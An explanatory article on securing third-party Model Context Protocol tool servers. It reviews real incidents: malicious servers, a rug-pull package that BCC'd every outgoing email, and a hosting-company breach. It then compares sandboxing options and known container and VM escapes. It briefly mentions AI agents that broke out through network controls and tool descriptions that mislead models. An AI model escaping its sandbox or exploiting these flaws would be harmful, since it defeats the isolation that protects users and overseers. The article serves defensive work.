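# Sandboxing, network restrictions, syscall filtering and code signing for third-party AI tool servers

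## What is a third-party tool server, and why does running one put a computer at risk?

A third-party tool server is a program, written by someone other than the user or the maker of the AI application, that lets an AI model act outside the conversation, for instance by reading a file, querying a database or calling a web service. Most of these servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. It sets the format of messages between application and server, so one server works with every application that follows the standard. Use has grown quickly, and in July 2026 the project that maintains the standard reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

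Anyone can publish a server with little checking. The security firm OX examined 15,465 servers in public indexes and found no vetting by the marketplaces, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Many servers run on the user's own computer, where by default they have all the rights of the person who started them, so a weather server can also read that person's tax returns. Sandboxing, system call filtering and network restrictions can remove the rights a server doesn't need. Code signing instead helps users know who wrote the program.

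### From request to result

The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or Cursor. It runs the conversation, passes text to and from the model, and starts or connects to tool servers. A tool server offers one or more tools, each a function with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. In MCP documents, a client is a connector inside the host. The host creates one client per server, and for most purposes the client can count as part of the host.

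An invented server makes the sequence easier to follow. Suppose a bookkeeper installs an invoice server, a small program by a stranger that reads PDF invoices from one folder and sends their pages to a single text-recognition host, ocr.example. It offers one tool, `read_invoice`, whose only input is a file name. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, a call runs like this:

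1. The host sends the server a `tools/list` message. The server replies with the name, description and input schema of `read_invoice`, and the host places them in the model's context, the text the model works from.
2. The bookkeeper asks what the printer's March invoice comes to. The model outputs a structured request: the tool `read_invoice`, with the file name `printer-march.pdf`.
3. The host may show this request to the bookkeeper for approval. It then sends the request to the server as a `tools/call` message.
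4. The server's own code runs. It opens the PDF, sends the pages to ocr.example and receives the text.
5. The server returns the text as its result. The host adds it to the model's context, and the model either answers the bookkeeper or requests another call.

The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the host stops it, for example after too many calls. A server may reply that it needs more input, and the host then repeats the call with the answer attached. Since the July 2026 version of the standard, each request is self-contained, with no opening handshake or session.

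The model only produces text and never accesses the PDF or the network. All handling of the invoice happens in step 4, in code that neither the model nor the host inspects.

### How a local server starts, and what it inherits

A tool server is local if it runs on the user's machine and remote if it runs on its operator's. Local servers usually communicate over standard input and output (stdio), the streams every program has for receiving and sending data. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes how the host launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges lines of text with it over these streams.

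What the host launches is a command in a configuration file. The tutorial *MCP architecture explained* has a typical one, for a server that reads files:

`npx -y @modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem /home/user/docs`

`npx` runs packages from npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. If the package is not yet on the machine, `npx` first downloads it and its dependencies. The `-y` flag skips the confirmation prompt. Because the command gives no version number, a fresh machine gets whichever release the registry serves that day. The path at the end is an argument passed to the server, and only the server's own code restricts it to that folder. If that code is malicious or has a bug, nothing else will keep the server inside the folder.

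Running a tool server is risky because of how operating systems grant access. A running program, called a process, can compute within its own memory, but only the kernel, the core of the operating system, can reach the disk or the network directly. For anything else, such as opening a file or starting a network connection, the process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks each request before acting on it. For files, it mainly checks whether the user account that owns the process may open the file. It does not normally consider which program made the request or why. When one process starts another, the new process runs under the same account.

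So the invoice server has the same access as the bookkeeper. It needs only one folder, but it can also open the email archive, the browser profile and the private keys for logging in to other machines. It also receives environment variables, which are named settings that a process passes to the processes it starts. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in them. A host can remove some of these variables before launching the server, but on Linux a process can usually read the environment of the same user's other processes. The server needs to contact only one network destination, but it can contact any, including an attacker's machine, the office file server or a database that listens only on the local computer.

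According to *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), local MCP servers normally run as subprocesses of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges with no isolation. The paper contrasts this with Android, where an app declares the permissions it needs and the system enforces them while the app runs. MCP defines messages and roles but leaves enforcement to the host.

One design principle of the Model Context Protocol is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host can enforce this for messages because it chooses what to send to each server. But a server running as a local process can search the disk for the host's saved conversations and for the configuration file, which may contain other servers' keys. The stdio channel keeps other programs from talking to the server but doesn't restrict the server's access to their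 files.

### Why approval prompts come too late

Many hosts show a prompt before tool calls, and under the specification a person should always be able to deny a call. That prompt appears at step 3 of the sequence above, after the server's code has already been running for some time.

Some of the server's code may have run during installation, because an npm package can include a script that npm runs at that point. One package, `mcp-server-github`, imitated the name of the official GitHub server, and its script sent out the machine's name and working directory on every install, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in an open database of flawed and malicious packages. More code can run at launch. The host has to start the server process before it can send even `tools/list`, and the process can do other work before any message arrives. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude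 and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Windows test by the security firm Apiiro in which a fake crypto-exchange server fetched its encrypted payload about 18 seconds after it started. The malware was running before the agent's first tool call, so refusing every call would not have stopped it.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires any host that offers one-click set-up of local servers to show the full command, including its arguments, and wait for the user's approval, so the user can refuse before any code runs. This can catch an attack in the command itself. The document gives the example of a line that starts a package and then uploads the user's private SSH key, which anyone who knows the shell would notice. If the hostile code is inside the package, though, the command shows only a name, and a bookkeeper looking at `npx -y invoice-server` has no way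 to judge whether it is safe. Approval is also all or nothing, because it gives the server every right the user's account has. The document recommends but does not require running servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges, which would greatly limit the damage from a mistaken approval.

Even for the call itself, the prompt can show the tool's name and inputs but not what the code will do with them. Bühler and colleagues reprint part of a Google Maps server whose place-lookup function builds the address 35.34.36.78 from a list of character codes and substitutes it for maps.googleapis.com. A user who approved the lookup would be sending the request to a stranger's machine.

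### Remote servers

Connecting to a remote server starts no new process on the user's computer. The host sends each message as an HTTP request to a web address, a transport that Model Context Protocol (2026) calls Streamable HTTP. The server therefore has no direct way to open the user's files. The user's sandbox cannot restrict the server either, because the server's system calls go to a kernel on someone else's machine. The user also cannot tell which code is running there, or whether the operator has replaced it.

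The user can still control what the host sends to a remote server, including both content and the authority to act on the user's behalf. Since July 2026 each HTTP request has had to carry the method and the tool name in its headers, so a company can place a gateway on its network that blocks calls to a particular tool without parsing the message body. Many servers also act on an account held elsewhere, such as a code repository or a mailbox, with an access token that the user granted. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service behind the server receives only the server's identity, with no information about the agent or the purpose of a call. A token that covers only one repository therefore limits what a remote server can do, and is often the only limit the user has. Local measures don't apply to data once it has reached the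 server.

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends a local server for private data, to reduce the risk of leaks. Following that advice alone increases the exposure, because an unrestricted local server can get every document on the machine, while a remote server gets only the documents the host sends it. The advice makes sense when combined with the agency's other recommendations, such as isolating each tool at the operating-system level and passing outgoing connections through a filtering proxy.

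Many servers run locally but rely on a remote service. A sandbox can confine the invoice server on the bookkeeper's computer, but the server works by sending pages to ocr.example, and the bookkeeper can't control what that service's operator does with them.

### Malicious, compromised and vulnerable servers

A tool server can harm its user in several ways, and the remedies differ. A malicious server is designed to do harm from its first release, such as an invoice server written to steal invoices. A compromised server was legitimate until an attacker altered it, perhaps by taking over the author's npm account and adding a few lines to the next release. A vulnerable server is legitimate, but an attacker can take it over through its inputs. For example, an attacker posing as a supplier emails a specially built PDF, the bookkeeper saves it to the folder, and a bug in the PDF-reading code lets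 the file run its own commands.

Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, group the people behind malicious and compromised servers together as supply-chain adversaries, since both get their own code onto the user's machine. Recovery, however, depends on the type of server. Users can usually return to a safe earlier release of a compromised server, but a malicious server has no such release. A vulnerable server has a well-meaning author who can fix it. In a "rug pull", an author gains users with a harmless server and then ships a hostile update. To the user this looks like a compromise, but the attacker is the rightful publisher and holds the genuine account and keys.

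It is uncertain how common malicious and vulnerable servers are. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (June 2025), a preliminary automated audit, found that nearly 8% of servers looked potentially malicious. VirusTotal cautions, however, that careless authors publish critical vulnerabilities with no ill intent. Huang and colleagues found that 2,846 of the 6,137 servers they analysed (46.4%) handled authorization insecurely, for example by accepting calls from anyone once a single user had logged in. The studies used different methods and samples, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but it seems likely that vulnerable servers far outnumber malicious ones.

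### What can it do, and whose code is it?

There are two kinds of defence against such servers. The first, isolation, limits what the server's process can do. A sandbox is any arrangement, enforced from outside the process, that limits the files, system calls and network destinations it can use. A common form is the container, a process or group of processes to which the kernel gives a separate view of files, network and other processes. Containers still share that kernel with the rest of the machine. Good isolation would let the invoice server read only its own program files and one folder, and connect only to ocr.example.

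Checking provenance means establishing whose code a file contains. The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A digital signature ties a fingerprint to a key. The publisher computes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. A listing in the official MCP registry is weaker evidence of origin, though it is easy to mistake for more. Errico and colleagues note that a listing requires only proof that the publisher controls a GitHub repository or a web domain, with no code review or malware scan.

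Answering one question does not answer the other. If the malicious PDF takes over the invoice server, the server's signature is still valid, because the code is exactly what its honest author released, and only isolation limits the damage. If the bookkeeper installs an impostor's invoice server in a perfect sandbox, the server cannot reach the email archive or the SSH keys, but it can still read every invoice in the folder because the sandbox has to allow that.

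## How have tool servers been turned against their users?

On 26 November 2026, the security firm Apiiro reported two fake crypto-exchange servers, including the one that started its malware before any tool call. They posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, exchanges whose traders earn points toward giveaways of new tokens, and offered to check a wallet's points and eligibility. The attack required the user only to copy one of the servers from GitHub and add it to the configuration of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

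### Servers built to steal

The attackers put much of their effort into ranking high in GitHub's search results. The Hacker News reports that Apiiro tried 54 searches a developer might run, and one of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of them. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 looked batch-created. A bot had written all but 104 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. A developer who judges projects by their stars and recent activity would have thought these were popular and well maintained.

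The malware got its start from a decorator, a line of Python that attaches extra code to a function. This one sat on the server's main function and launched a background task as soon as the server started. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), a summary of Apiiro's findings, gives the sequence on a Windows machine:

1. The server installed the Python packages it needed and downloaded an encrypted file of about 10 megabytes.
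2. It started a second, hidden Python process, which loaded the malware straight into memory.
3. The malware, a password and wallet stealer with the name Beretta, collected data from browsers, crypto wallets, the password manager KeePass and chat applications, and sent it to the attackers' machine.
4. One file did reach the disk, under a name that resembles a component of Microsoft's Edge browser. A changed entry in the user's Windows registry made Windows load it.
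5. That file watched the clipboard. When the user copied a crypto address, it substituted one of 23 addresses belonging to the attackers.

None of this relied on a bug in the agent or on misleading the model. The 23 addresses received about $49,900 between February and mid-November, but it is unclear how much of that came through tool servers. Apiiro counted 36 live repositories in the operation. Most were trading bots and wallet tools, and only two were MCP servers. Apiiro did not publish a victim count, so the two servers may have brought in most of the money or none of it.

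Other attackers have placed malicious servers in public registries, where a listing can look like an endorsement. In early 2026 the security firm Straiker described a doctored copy of a server for the Oura health ring, which victims could find through GitHub search or an MCP registry. The copy installed a different stealer, StealC, and created a scheduled task, disguised as an audio driver, to rerun the malware. Island, another security firm, later found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories posing as MCP servers or as "skills", add-ons that teach an agent a task. That wave peaked in April 2026, and the repositories appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues.

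In a campaign that Elastic Security Labs documented in October 2026, the attackers also targeted the host. A fake start-up accelerator called Apex offered crypto companies free AI credits and gave them a coding agent and an MCP server through npm. The agent was a copy of a genuine one, with 1,351 of its 1,363 files unchanged (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gefälschter Accelerator kapert Agenten über npm*). The changed files overwrote two environment variables so that every request meant for the AI model went to the attackers' server. In Elastic's test, the agent sent a local file's contents to that server after reading the file just once.

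### An update that copied every email

Early versions of the npm package `postmark-mcp` only let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added a single line of code that BCC'd every outgoing message to the package's publisher. Koi, the security firm that discovered the change, found that the mail at risk included password resets and invoices. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also gives 1.0.16 as the version in which the package turned malicious.

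The publisher made the change himself, so this was a rug pull, not a compromise. He was also an impostor who, Koi found, had copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark states that it had no involvement with the package and had never published its own server on npm. Users therefore had working software with a familiar name, and no genuine npm package to compare it with.

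Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* gives 15 September as the date the tool was first published, two days before the altered version. If so, hardly anyone had time to come to depend on it. That doesn't fit well with Koi's account, in which the tool built up trust over fifteen clean versions until developers relied on it every day.

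The package was downloaded 1,643 times in total, according to the same source. Koi, which sells a product for screening packages, estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It based this on 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that a fifth were in active use, and it calls the result a guess. The true figure could be far lower, because a download can come from an automated scanner or from one developer installing twice. The publisher deleted the package when Koi contacted him, but this did not affect copies already on people's machines.

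The altered line stole messages without opening private files, starting another program or contacting the publisher's machine. The server sent each message to Postmark as usual, and Postmark's own systems delivered the extra copy. An approval prompt would not have revealed the theft, because the server's code added the address after the user had approved the call.

An outsider who took over an honest author's npm account could deliver the same line the same way. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study that built working examples of hostile servers, notes that some configurations fetch the newest package at each launch and that most hosts start every configured server automatically, without asking again. A user who approved a harmless version can therefore be running a hostile one after the next launch.

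### A break-in through an honest server

Mittwald, a German hosting company for web agencies, ran a remote MCP server that let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio, its control panel for websites. An attacker exploited a flaw in the server to get into 56 customer projects. Mittwald took eight days to notice, according to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026).

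The attacker prepared openly as an ordinary customer. According to Mittwald's timeline, as relayed in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), he first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026. From 23 October he registered test accounts and tried simple injection attacks, in which an input contains commands that a program will carry out if it doesn't check its input properly. On 27 October he opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald spotted odd behaviour on 4 November, traced it to the MCP server and switched the server off.

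He took session tokens. A service issues a token when a user logs in, and the user's software sends it with each later request instead of the password. Anyone with a copy can act as that user, and two-factor authentication doesn't help because that check happens before the token is issued. Mittwald's MCP server handled the tokens of every customer who used it, and each token gave access to all the projects its owner could reach, which for a web agency could include many clients' sites.

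Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Mittwald* that Mittwald had not explained the flaw by 13 November or determined whether it was in the company's own code or in an MCP library. If it was in a library, other companies' servers may have the same flaw. A second attack, overnight from 11 to 12 November, went through Mittwald's website, and the company detected no access to internal systems. Managing director Robert Meyer believes the attacker used AI tools, because some steps followed one another within seconds. But an ordinary script is just as fast, and Mittwald offered no other evidence.

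The attacker worked entirely on Mittwald's machines or through its web interfaces, and did not need to run a program on any customer's computer to break in.

### Flaws that a tester found first

Mittwald's customers learned of the flaw after an attacker had used it. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched for such flaws in remote servers. In four rounds during July 2026, he gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package registries and internet-wide scans, and confirmed 640 working MCP servers. He then tested 414 of them with Corvus, a tool he wrote to send requests that a well-built server should refuse or handle safely.

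The tests turned up 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some were long-known web security flaws, such as SQL injection, in which the server's database runs a caller's text as a command. Others let a caller choose a web address for the server to fetch. Padilla tried this with an internal Amazon address from which cloud machines can obtain their own access keys. One server took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the normal 0.3. He reads the delay as a sign that the server had tried to connect, but a delay is weaker evidence than a retrieved key would be.

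Another type of attack exploits the way MCP splits up long lists. When a list is too long for one message, the server sends part of it with a "cursor", a marker that the client returns to get the next part. If the server uses the cursor as part of a file path, a caller can change it to point to a file outside the intended folder.

Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, the usual standard for granting a program limited access to an account. Its absence is alarming on a server that handles private data but harmless on one that gives out train times. He counted 687 tools across the confirmed servers that offered to run shell commands with no access control. These are more worrying, because a stranger who found a server with such a tool could ask it to run a program.

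The 68 flaws don't give a rate of vulnerable servers, since one server can have several. Only 19 of the advisories were fully public when Padilla wrote, and the other 49 were still under embargo to give developers time to respond. Many of the servers may also have had few users or none, since 41.6% of the 464 he confirmed in the third round had vanished three days later. Meanwhile, coding agents keep installing abandoned servers whose serious flaws nobody is fixing, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*.

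### What the marketplaces check

The security firm OX counted 15,465 public index entries for servers in five registries and found no vetting in these marketplaces. Removing duplicates left 5,095 distinct hostnames, OX's research lead explains in a contributed article for The Hacker News. Of those hostnames, 2.3% no longer led anywhere. Six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. An attacker who registered one would receive requests from every agent still configured to use the old server, without having to break into the server or change its code.

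A smaller share, 0.45%, routed traffic through consumer tunnelling services, which let a program on a home computer accept connections from the internet. OX also warns that a remote server can run code quite different from the code in its public repository, so even a careful review of the repository would give little assurance about what the server runs.

OX sells security products, and its conclusion that companies must do the checking themselves is good for its business. But researchers with nothing similar to sell support its main point. Zhao and colleagues at the National University of Singapore wrote in 2025 that anyone could publish a server on GitHub or npm, and that the dedicated directories Smithery, MCP.so and Glama had no robust auditing. Both accounts concern the lack of a barrier. OX's figures describe where servers are and who might take over their addresses, but don't include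 a count of servers caught stealing.

### How common are attacks?

These cases don't show how often tool servers are turned against their users. Apiiro and Koi published no count of confirmed victims, and Mittwald's 56 projects come from a single company. Island's count of repositories that attackers had put up gives little indication of how many people ran them. The reports also come largely from firms that sell protection, which have good reason to publicise striking attacks, while servers that run without incident don't make the news.

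Attacks may also be undercounted. Koi noticed `postmark-mcp` because its scanner flagged a change in behaviour, but a server that copied emails from its first version onward would have shown no such change. Zhao and colleagues could generate large numbers of malicious servers at almost no cost, and the scanners they tried did not reliably catch them. The known cases show that these attacks happen and how they work, but not whether a user who installs ten servers runs a serious risk or a remote one.

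### What the attacks had to do

The cases have several harmful actions in common, however the hostile code reached the machine. The table covers actions by programs and by outside callers. It leaves out attacks that work through words alone, which Zhao and colleagues also demonstrated, such as a tool description that induces the model to hand over more information than the task requires.

| Action | Where it occurred | On whose machine |
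|---|---|---|
| Run code as soon as the host starts the server | Fake exchange servers | User's |
| Download more code from another host | Fake exchange servers | User's |
| Start another program | Fake exchange servers | User's |
| Read files unrelated to the server's job | Fake exchange servers (browser data, wallets, saved passwords) | User's |
| Write a file or change a system setting so that malware runs again | Fake exchange servers; Oura copy | User's |
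| Read and alter the clipboard | Fake exchange servers | User's |
| Send data to a host the server's job does not involve | Fake exchange servers | User's |
| Send data out through a service the server must use | `postmark-mcp` | User's, then Postmark's |
| Read credentials the server handles for its users | Mittwald | Operator's |
| Use a stolen credential to act as its owner | Mittwald | Operator's |
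| Make the server query a database, open a file or contact an internal address for an outsider | Flaws that Padilla reported | Operator's |

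## What kinds of sandbox can hold a tool server, and how strong is each?

A sandbox removes most of the rights that a local server inherits from its user's account before any of the server's code runs. Sandboxes differ in which code performs the checks, and an attacker must find a flaw in that code to escape. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) uses this difference to sort sandboxes into those that rely on the kernel shared with the rest of the machine, those that rely on a programming language's runtime, and those that give the program its own kernel.

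Convenience matters as well as strength. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The sample was small and came mostly from his own contacts and university forums, so the figure is only a rough signal. The obstacles they named included setting up the environment and sharing files with it.

### Rules on a single process

The lightest sandbox leaves the process where it is and adds checks in the kernel. Linux has had one called Landlock since version 5.13. The kernel's manual page, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), describes how a process restricts itself. The process lists the kinds of action to block by default, such as reading or writing files, adds exceptions for particular folders or port numbers, and then tells the kernel to enforce these rules. Every process it starts afterwards inherits the rules, and none of these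 processes can loosen them. No step needs administrator rights, so a small launcher can confine itself and then start the tool server.

For the invoice server, the exceptions would cover its program files, the system libraries and the invoice folder. The server then couldn't open the email archive, even though the bookkeeper's account owns the file. Landlock also stops the server from inspecting processes outside its own sandbox, so it can't read access keys from another program's environment that way.

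But Landlock has gaps. A confined server can still read the size and date of a file it cannot open, and can change the file's permissions. Files that were open before the rules took effect stay usable. Older kernels also support fewer restrictions, and limits on UDP traffic arrived much later than limits on files. Salaün advises developers to apply whatever restrictions the running kernel supports and continue without the rest. That makes sense for a program protecting itself, but a host about to run third-party code should at least warn the user that part of the protection is missing.

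macOS has a similar kernel feature, Seatbelt, which applies a written profile of allowed actions to a process. Apple has deprecated `sandbox-exec`, the command that starts a program under such a profile, but several agent sandboxes still depend on Seatbelt. On Windows, an AppContainer gives the process a restricted identity on top of the user's own. A file opens only if its permissions admit both, so the user's documents are off limits until someone grants access.

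These rules add very little to start-up time. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a sandbox built from unprivileged Linux features, sets a target of under 10 milliseconds. Writing the rules is harder, because a server may fail with an obscure error if they omit one library, and a rule that is too broad protects nothing. The whole kernel also has to be trustworthy. Prasakis considers containers weaker than virtual machines but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on which attacks are considered.

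### Containers

Landlock blocks access to the email archive, while a container gives the server no path to it. Linux creates the container's separate view of the system with namespaces, each of which gives a group of processes its own version of a resource, such as the process list, the network interfaces or the tree of mounted folders. The container engine also drops most capabilities (the separate powers that make up administrator rights on Linux) and limits memory and processor time.

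In rootless mode, the container engine runs under an ordinary account, and the administrator inside the container has only that account's rights outside it. This protects the rest of the machine from a mistake in the engine. It does less to protect the bookkeeper's invoices, email and SSH keys, because a server that escaped would have the rights of the account that owns them.

Containers require trust in the kernel and in the program that sets them up. On Linux that program is usually runc, which Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use by default. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three flaws that let a container with specially chosen mounts bypass runc's limits on writing to the kernel's control files and escape. AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory* lists releases up to 1.2.7 and 1.3.2 among those affected. Updating runc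 fixes the flaws.

A milder flaw followed in 2026. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), a hostile container image, the packaged files a container starts from, could make older versions of runc delete certain files on the host or create links there. This could happen while runc was still preparing the container, before any of the server's code had run. Docker's users were safe because Docker puts a read-only layer over the affected folder, but Podman and containerd do not, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-41579*.

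The start-up delay from a container is small for a tool server, which usually starts once and stays up for the whole session. For two of the servers that Bühler and colleagues timed, a container added roughly 160 to 320 milliseconds to a start that otherwise took 340 to 680. *Sandlock* calls this kind of overhead out of proportion, but its example is a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

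### Why a shared kernel matters

On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail. Linux keeps the contents of recently read files in an area of memory called the page cache, which all processes on the machine share. Copy Fail let an unprivileged process overwrite parts of the cached copy of any file it could read. Docker (2026) says the exploit was trivial and worked on every unpatched kernel shipped since 2017. A working exploit was circulating by 1 May, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026).

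Namespaces did not prevent the attack because they do not divide the page cache. In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) altered the cached copy of runc from an unprivileged container. The next time the host ran runc, it executed the altered code as root, the administrator account with full control of the system. Scanners that check files on disk would have missed the change because it never reached the disk.

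Im lists the measures that did stop the attack. Patching the kernel removed the cause, and Docker calls this the real fix. A system call filter also worked if it blocked the little-used type of socket through which the exploit reached the flawed code, which Docker's default filter had allowed. gVisor and virtual machines stopped the attack too, because a program inside them does not use the host's page cache. Docker blocked the socket type in version 29.4.2, but that release broke networking for many 32-bit programs, and version 29.4.3 narrowed the block.

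A sandbox can't always block the kernel feature that contains a flaw, because ordinary programs may need it. In September 2026, the security firm DepthFirst published an exploit for a flaw in Unix sockets, which programs use all the time to talk to one another on the same machine. The exploit takes an unprivileged process from inside a container to root on the host. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* that kernel developers had fixed the flaw on 6 August, but Ubuntu's two main long-term releases were still vulnerable when the exploit came out. He found no confirmed attacks using it.

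Landlock has the same weakness. It has no rule for that socket type, so a server allowed to read the system libraries could have used Copy Fail to change them for every other program.

Whether the sandbox shared the host's kernel would have made no difference in most of the attacks seen so far. The published steps of the fake exchange servers needed only normal user rights, and a correctly configured container would have kept the servers from reaching the browser data and wallets. A shared kernel is a serious risk when the attacker expects a sandbox and uses a public exploit, or when the machine is months behind on updates.

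### gVisor, a kernel in user space

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the server and the real one. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program that receives the server's system calls and carries them out itself. It still needs the host kernel for some work, but it uses a much narrower set of calls. An attacker has to take over the Sentry first and then break out of the restrictions around it.

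gVisor helps because its code is different from Linux's. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) discusses a flaw in how Linux handles raw network packets. gVisor has its own implementation of that feature, without the bug, and also switches the feature off by default. Some network tools therefore don't work until someone turns it back on.

Other incompatibilities are harder to predict. *Sandlock* mentions build tools that depend on subtle details of system calls. gVisor's documentation describes a problem on the custom networks that Docker Compose creates, where a program inside gVisor cannot look up the names of other containers or public websites. The invoice server would start normally on such a network and then fail to find ocr.example. System calls also take longer, which slows a server that reads thousands of small files far more than one that mostly waits for a web service.

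### Micro virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor keeps its memory separate from the host's. A microVM reduces this design to a few simulated devices and a small Linux system. Amazon's Firecracker microVM boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). Amazon uses it to run customers' code on Lambda and Fargate. Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine, so users can keep their existing container images.

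A server in a microVM sees only the folders and communication channels that the user passes in. If it compromises the microVM's kernel, it controls a nearly empty virtual machine. The user still has to trust the program that simulates the devices and, on Linux, KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines.

Three attacks on KVM became public in the summer of 2026. *ITScape* (Kim, 2026), published in June, describes what Kim believes is the first exploit to escape from a KVM guest on Arm processors, which gives the attacker root on the host. Januscape, a flaw on Intel and AMD machines, followed in July with a public demonstration that crashes the host. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported Zapscape, a flaw also discovered by Kim that gives an attacker root on an Intel or AMD host.

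Januscape and Zapscape both depend on nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run others inside it. Few tool servers need it, so switching it off rarely causes problems. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, adds that the attack starts from root inside the guest. A server running there as an ordinary user would first have to exploit the guest's kernel to gain root, which would be easy on an old kernel with Copy Fail. The host and guest kernels therefore both need updates.

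On a Mac, Docker already runs Linux containers inside a virtual machine, so a server that escapes its container is still inside that virtual machine, not in macOS. How much this helps depends on what the virtual machine can access, and people commonly share their home folder with it.

A separate kernel protects the host, but data the user puts in the sandbox can still leave over the network. Prasakis treats the network as a separate boundary and cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face after exploiting a chain of flaws in their network controls.

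### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, first designed for web browsers. A WebAssembly program can only compute within its own block of memory and call functions that the surrounding runtime provides, so it cannot make system calls. If the runtime provides only a function for reading files under the invoice folder, the program has no way to request any other file.

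A WebAssembly server starts very quickly once the runtime has compiled its code. The main obstacle is compatibility, since someone has to build the server for WebAssembly. A typical Python or JavaScript server comes with an interpreter and dozens of packages, some of which contain machine code or start other programs. Only one of the 22 agent sandboxes in Prasakis's comparison, Capsule, uses WebAssembly as its sandboxing mechanism.

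The runtime must translate hostile code into machine code correctly, and every function it provides must check its inputs. A flaw in either gives the attacker the rights of the process that hosts the runtime, so it is sensible to run the runtime itself under Landlock or in a container.

### The invoice server in a container

Suppose the bookkeeper has a Linux machine with Docker and an image that already contains the server's code. The following command would replace the `npx` line in the host's configuration:

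```
docker run --rm -i \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --pids-limit 64 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/user/invoices,dst=/invoices,readonly \
  --env-file /home/user/.config/ocr.env \
  invoice-server:1.4.2
```

The `-i` flag keeps standard input open, so the host exchanges messages with the server as before. `--read-only` prevents changes to the container's own files, and `--tmpfs` adds a scratch folder in memory. The server runs as an ordinary user, has no capabilities and cannot gain any by starting another program. It gets half a gigabyte of memory and at most 64 processes and threads, so a bug can't freeze the computer.

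The `--mount` line gives the server read-only access to one folder. The bookkeeper's home directory doesn't exist inside the container. The passwords and keys in the host's environment don't either, because Docker passes on only the variables that the user lists. Here that list is a file with one entry, the access key for ocr.example.

Suppose a malicious PDF from a supplier takes over the server. The attacker can read the other invoices in the folder and use the key. He can also send both anywhere, because the command doesn't limit network destinations. But he can't reach the email archive or the SSH keys, and nothing he writes survives when the container stops.

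What an attacker can do with the key depends on its scope. A well-scoped key for ocr.example would let its holder submit pages up to a monthly limit, but not list earlier documents or change the account. Many services offer only one key with full rights, so the nearest substitute is a separate account for the server.

*Tracekit Box* describes a way to keep the key out of the sandbox. The virtual machine holds only a placeholder, and its traffic passes through a proxy on the host. The proxy swaps in the real key when a request goes to an approved address and carries the placeholder in the expected header. It blocks the placeholder or the key anywhere else in traffic it can read, and removes the key from responses. A hijacked server therefore has no key to copy for later use. The server can still make any request the key permits while running, so the key's scope matters just as much.

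### Settings that undo the boundary

When a server fails inside a container, the quickest fix is often to restore some of the access the container blocks. Online guides suggest many such fixes.

| Setting | Why people use it | What the server gains |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting `/var/run/docker.sock`, the engine's control socket | The server manages other containers | It can start a new container with the host's whole disk mounted |
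| `--network host` | The server needs a database on the same computer | Every service that listens only on the local machine |
| `--privileged` | It makes a permission error go away | Nearly all administrator powers and the machine's devices |
| Mounting the home directory | File paths work as they did before | Email, browser profile, SSH keys and saved access keys |
| `--pid host` | Debugging | A view of every process on the machine |

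Mounting the control socket read-only does not help, because the restriction applies to the socket's file and not to the commands sent through it. The engine normally runs as root, so a server with access to the socket effectively controls the machine. Landlock can block connections to such sockets from version 9 of its interface onward. A privileged container is little safer. Arnold warns that it may be able to start its own virtual machines, which is all an attacker needs to try Januscape.

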